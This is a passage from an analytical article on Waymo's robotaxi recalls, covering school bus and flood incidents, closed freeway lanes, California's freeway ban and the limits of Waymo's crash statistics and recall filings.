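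The school bus remedy was also incomplete. Waymo had installed it in every affected car by 17 November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a January case in which a car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, changing how the software ranks its actions could not have prevented the error, because the software was acting on false information from the remote worker.

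In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review covering 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but someone has to see and report a violation before it can be cited, and school buses run less in summer.

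Waymo's flood precautions had a similar gap. From 20 April, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood, but these restrictions did not cover flooded streets with low speed limits. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

### Taking roads out of use

Waymo's interim remedies for freeways and floods are action masks on routes. Staff remove a road, or every road of a certain type in certain weather, and the car chooses among the rest. These masks don't depend on the car recognising the hazard, and staff can apply them quickly. Waymo restricted driving near flood-prone roads on the day of the April incident, months before it could have finished rewriting and testing the software.

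Removing selected roads works only if people know which ones to remove. Planned closures are on a schedule, but police can start a traffic break anywhere. This may be why the narrower limits of 6 November failed within three days. Removing all freeways is crude, but it is Waymo's only freeway measure that could not fail in this way, because it needs no list of closures.

The ban covers only California, but Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere. The five areas affected are the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Trips to an airport or across a city can take much longer on local streets, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, which gives no figures.

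A hypothetical 15-mile trip takes 15 minutes on a freeway at 60 mph and 36 minutes on streets averaging 25 mph. At USDOT's value of time, the extra 21 minutes cost a person travelling alone about $7.60, equivalent to a death risk of 5.6 in 10 million. A human driver's risk of a fatal accident in 15 minutes is about 2.5 in 10 million. Therefore, even if the streets carried no risk, the slower trip would be worthwhile for the passenger only if the car were more than twice as dangerous on the freeway as an average human driver.

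Passengers' own interests are thus a poor justification for the ban, unless Waymo's cars are very bad at driving on freeways. Protecting the workers behind the cones is a better one. They gain nothing from a passenger's quicker trip, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave their presence as its reason for calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". A cap on the risk to people outside the car would protect the workers no matter how much time passengers lost.

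Banning the cars from freeways could also increase other risks. Some passengers will switch to human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and the remaining Waymo trips will pass more pedestrians and junctions. Waymo can also no longer learn how its cars handle closures with nobody at the wheel, though it can still learn from test drives. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* (FOX 13 News), published after the withdrawal, also mentions these tests but not a return of driverless freeway trips.

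### Waymo's safety record

Waymo can reasonably argue that these incidents give a misleading picture of its cars. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company reports no injuries or collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, including those on US 101. It also reported no collisions from the school bus fault, and Tiền Phong says Waymo has linked only one collision to the fault with police signals. Potter quotes the company as calling the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents".

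Eleven incidents without a collision are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is fairly harmless. Even if the incidents were independent, the collision rate could be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The evidence is weaker still because cars that entered the same zone on the same night faced much the same workers and equipment.

Waymo's overall crash rates are stronger evidence. Potter reports the company's claim that its cars have had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, over the miles they have driven without a human at the wheel. If these figures are even roughly right, an average trip in a Waymo is much safer than one with a human driver, and a regulator that looked only at the recalls would miss this.

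But an average over all roads can hide poor performance on one kind of road. Suppose the human rate of serious crashes per mile were the same everywhere, and the cars drove 2 per cent of their miles on freeways. If their rate were twice the human rate on freeways and 95 per cent lower on all other roads, the overall reduction would still be 91 per cent. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has suspended them twice since, so its record probably comes mostly from streets. A fair test of the freeway ban would compare the cars' crash rate on freeways with the human rate on freeways.

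Waymo also calculated the reductions itself, and any such comparison depends on which human drivers and crashes it includes. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers a partial check. Its analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. It also reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles. Both findings can be true, because if a fleet drives four times as far and has three times as many crashes, its crash rate falls by a quarter.

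Waymo's comparison with human drivers is also useful for school buses. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass stopped buses, although the filing doesn't include the rates. One person passing a bus doesn't change how other people drive, but a software release can put the same mistake into 3,067 cars.

### What the filings leave out

Recall filings describe failures and seldom mention the times a car acted correctly. Waymo says it serves over half a million trips a week, or nearly 2.9 million between 1 October and 9 November. If one trip in ten used a freeway and one freeway trip in a thousand met a closed lane, the cars met about 290 closures and mishandled 11, a failure rate of nearly 4 per cent. If one freeway trip in a hundred met a closure, the rate was about 0.4 per cent. Only Waymo can say which estimate is closer, because the filings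 don't include the number of closures its cars handled correctly.

The filings don't show whether learning caused the errors either. Waymo left the cause field blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones. Elsewhere in the school bus filing, Waymo traces the fault to the new prediction method but doesn't say whether that method was learned or written by hand. The other two filings describe what the software did wrong but not why. A programmer could have written the priorities in the wrong order, or a neural network could have learned the wrong order from examples with too few closed lanes. The remedy depends on which happened, since a programmer can reorder a written rule in an afternoon, while a network needs new examples and retraining. There is also no sign that the cars were trying these actions in order to learn, so the recalls are not evidence about the safety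 of training.

Recall counts are a bad way to compare companies. Waymo had issued six by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, but it also has by far the most exposure. A competitor with a hundred cars and no freeway service could make worse choices and still have nothing to report about closed freeway lanes. The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, both claim to be safer than human drivers, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. The investigation is not a finding of a defect, and because it began after a single day of service, it reveals little about how the car handles closed lanes or floods.

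To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has set no timeline. The number of closures the cars have handled would be a better measure than miles driven on open freeway, which barely test for this fault. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000 would take about 3,000 separate closures without a mistake. A hundred test cars that each met a different closure every night could reach that number in a month, but seven cars passing the same cones should count as little more than one test.
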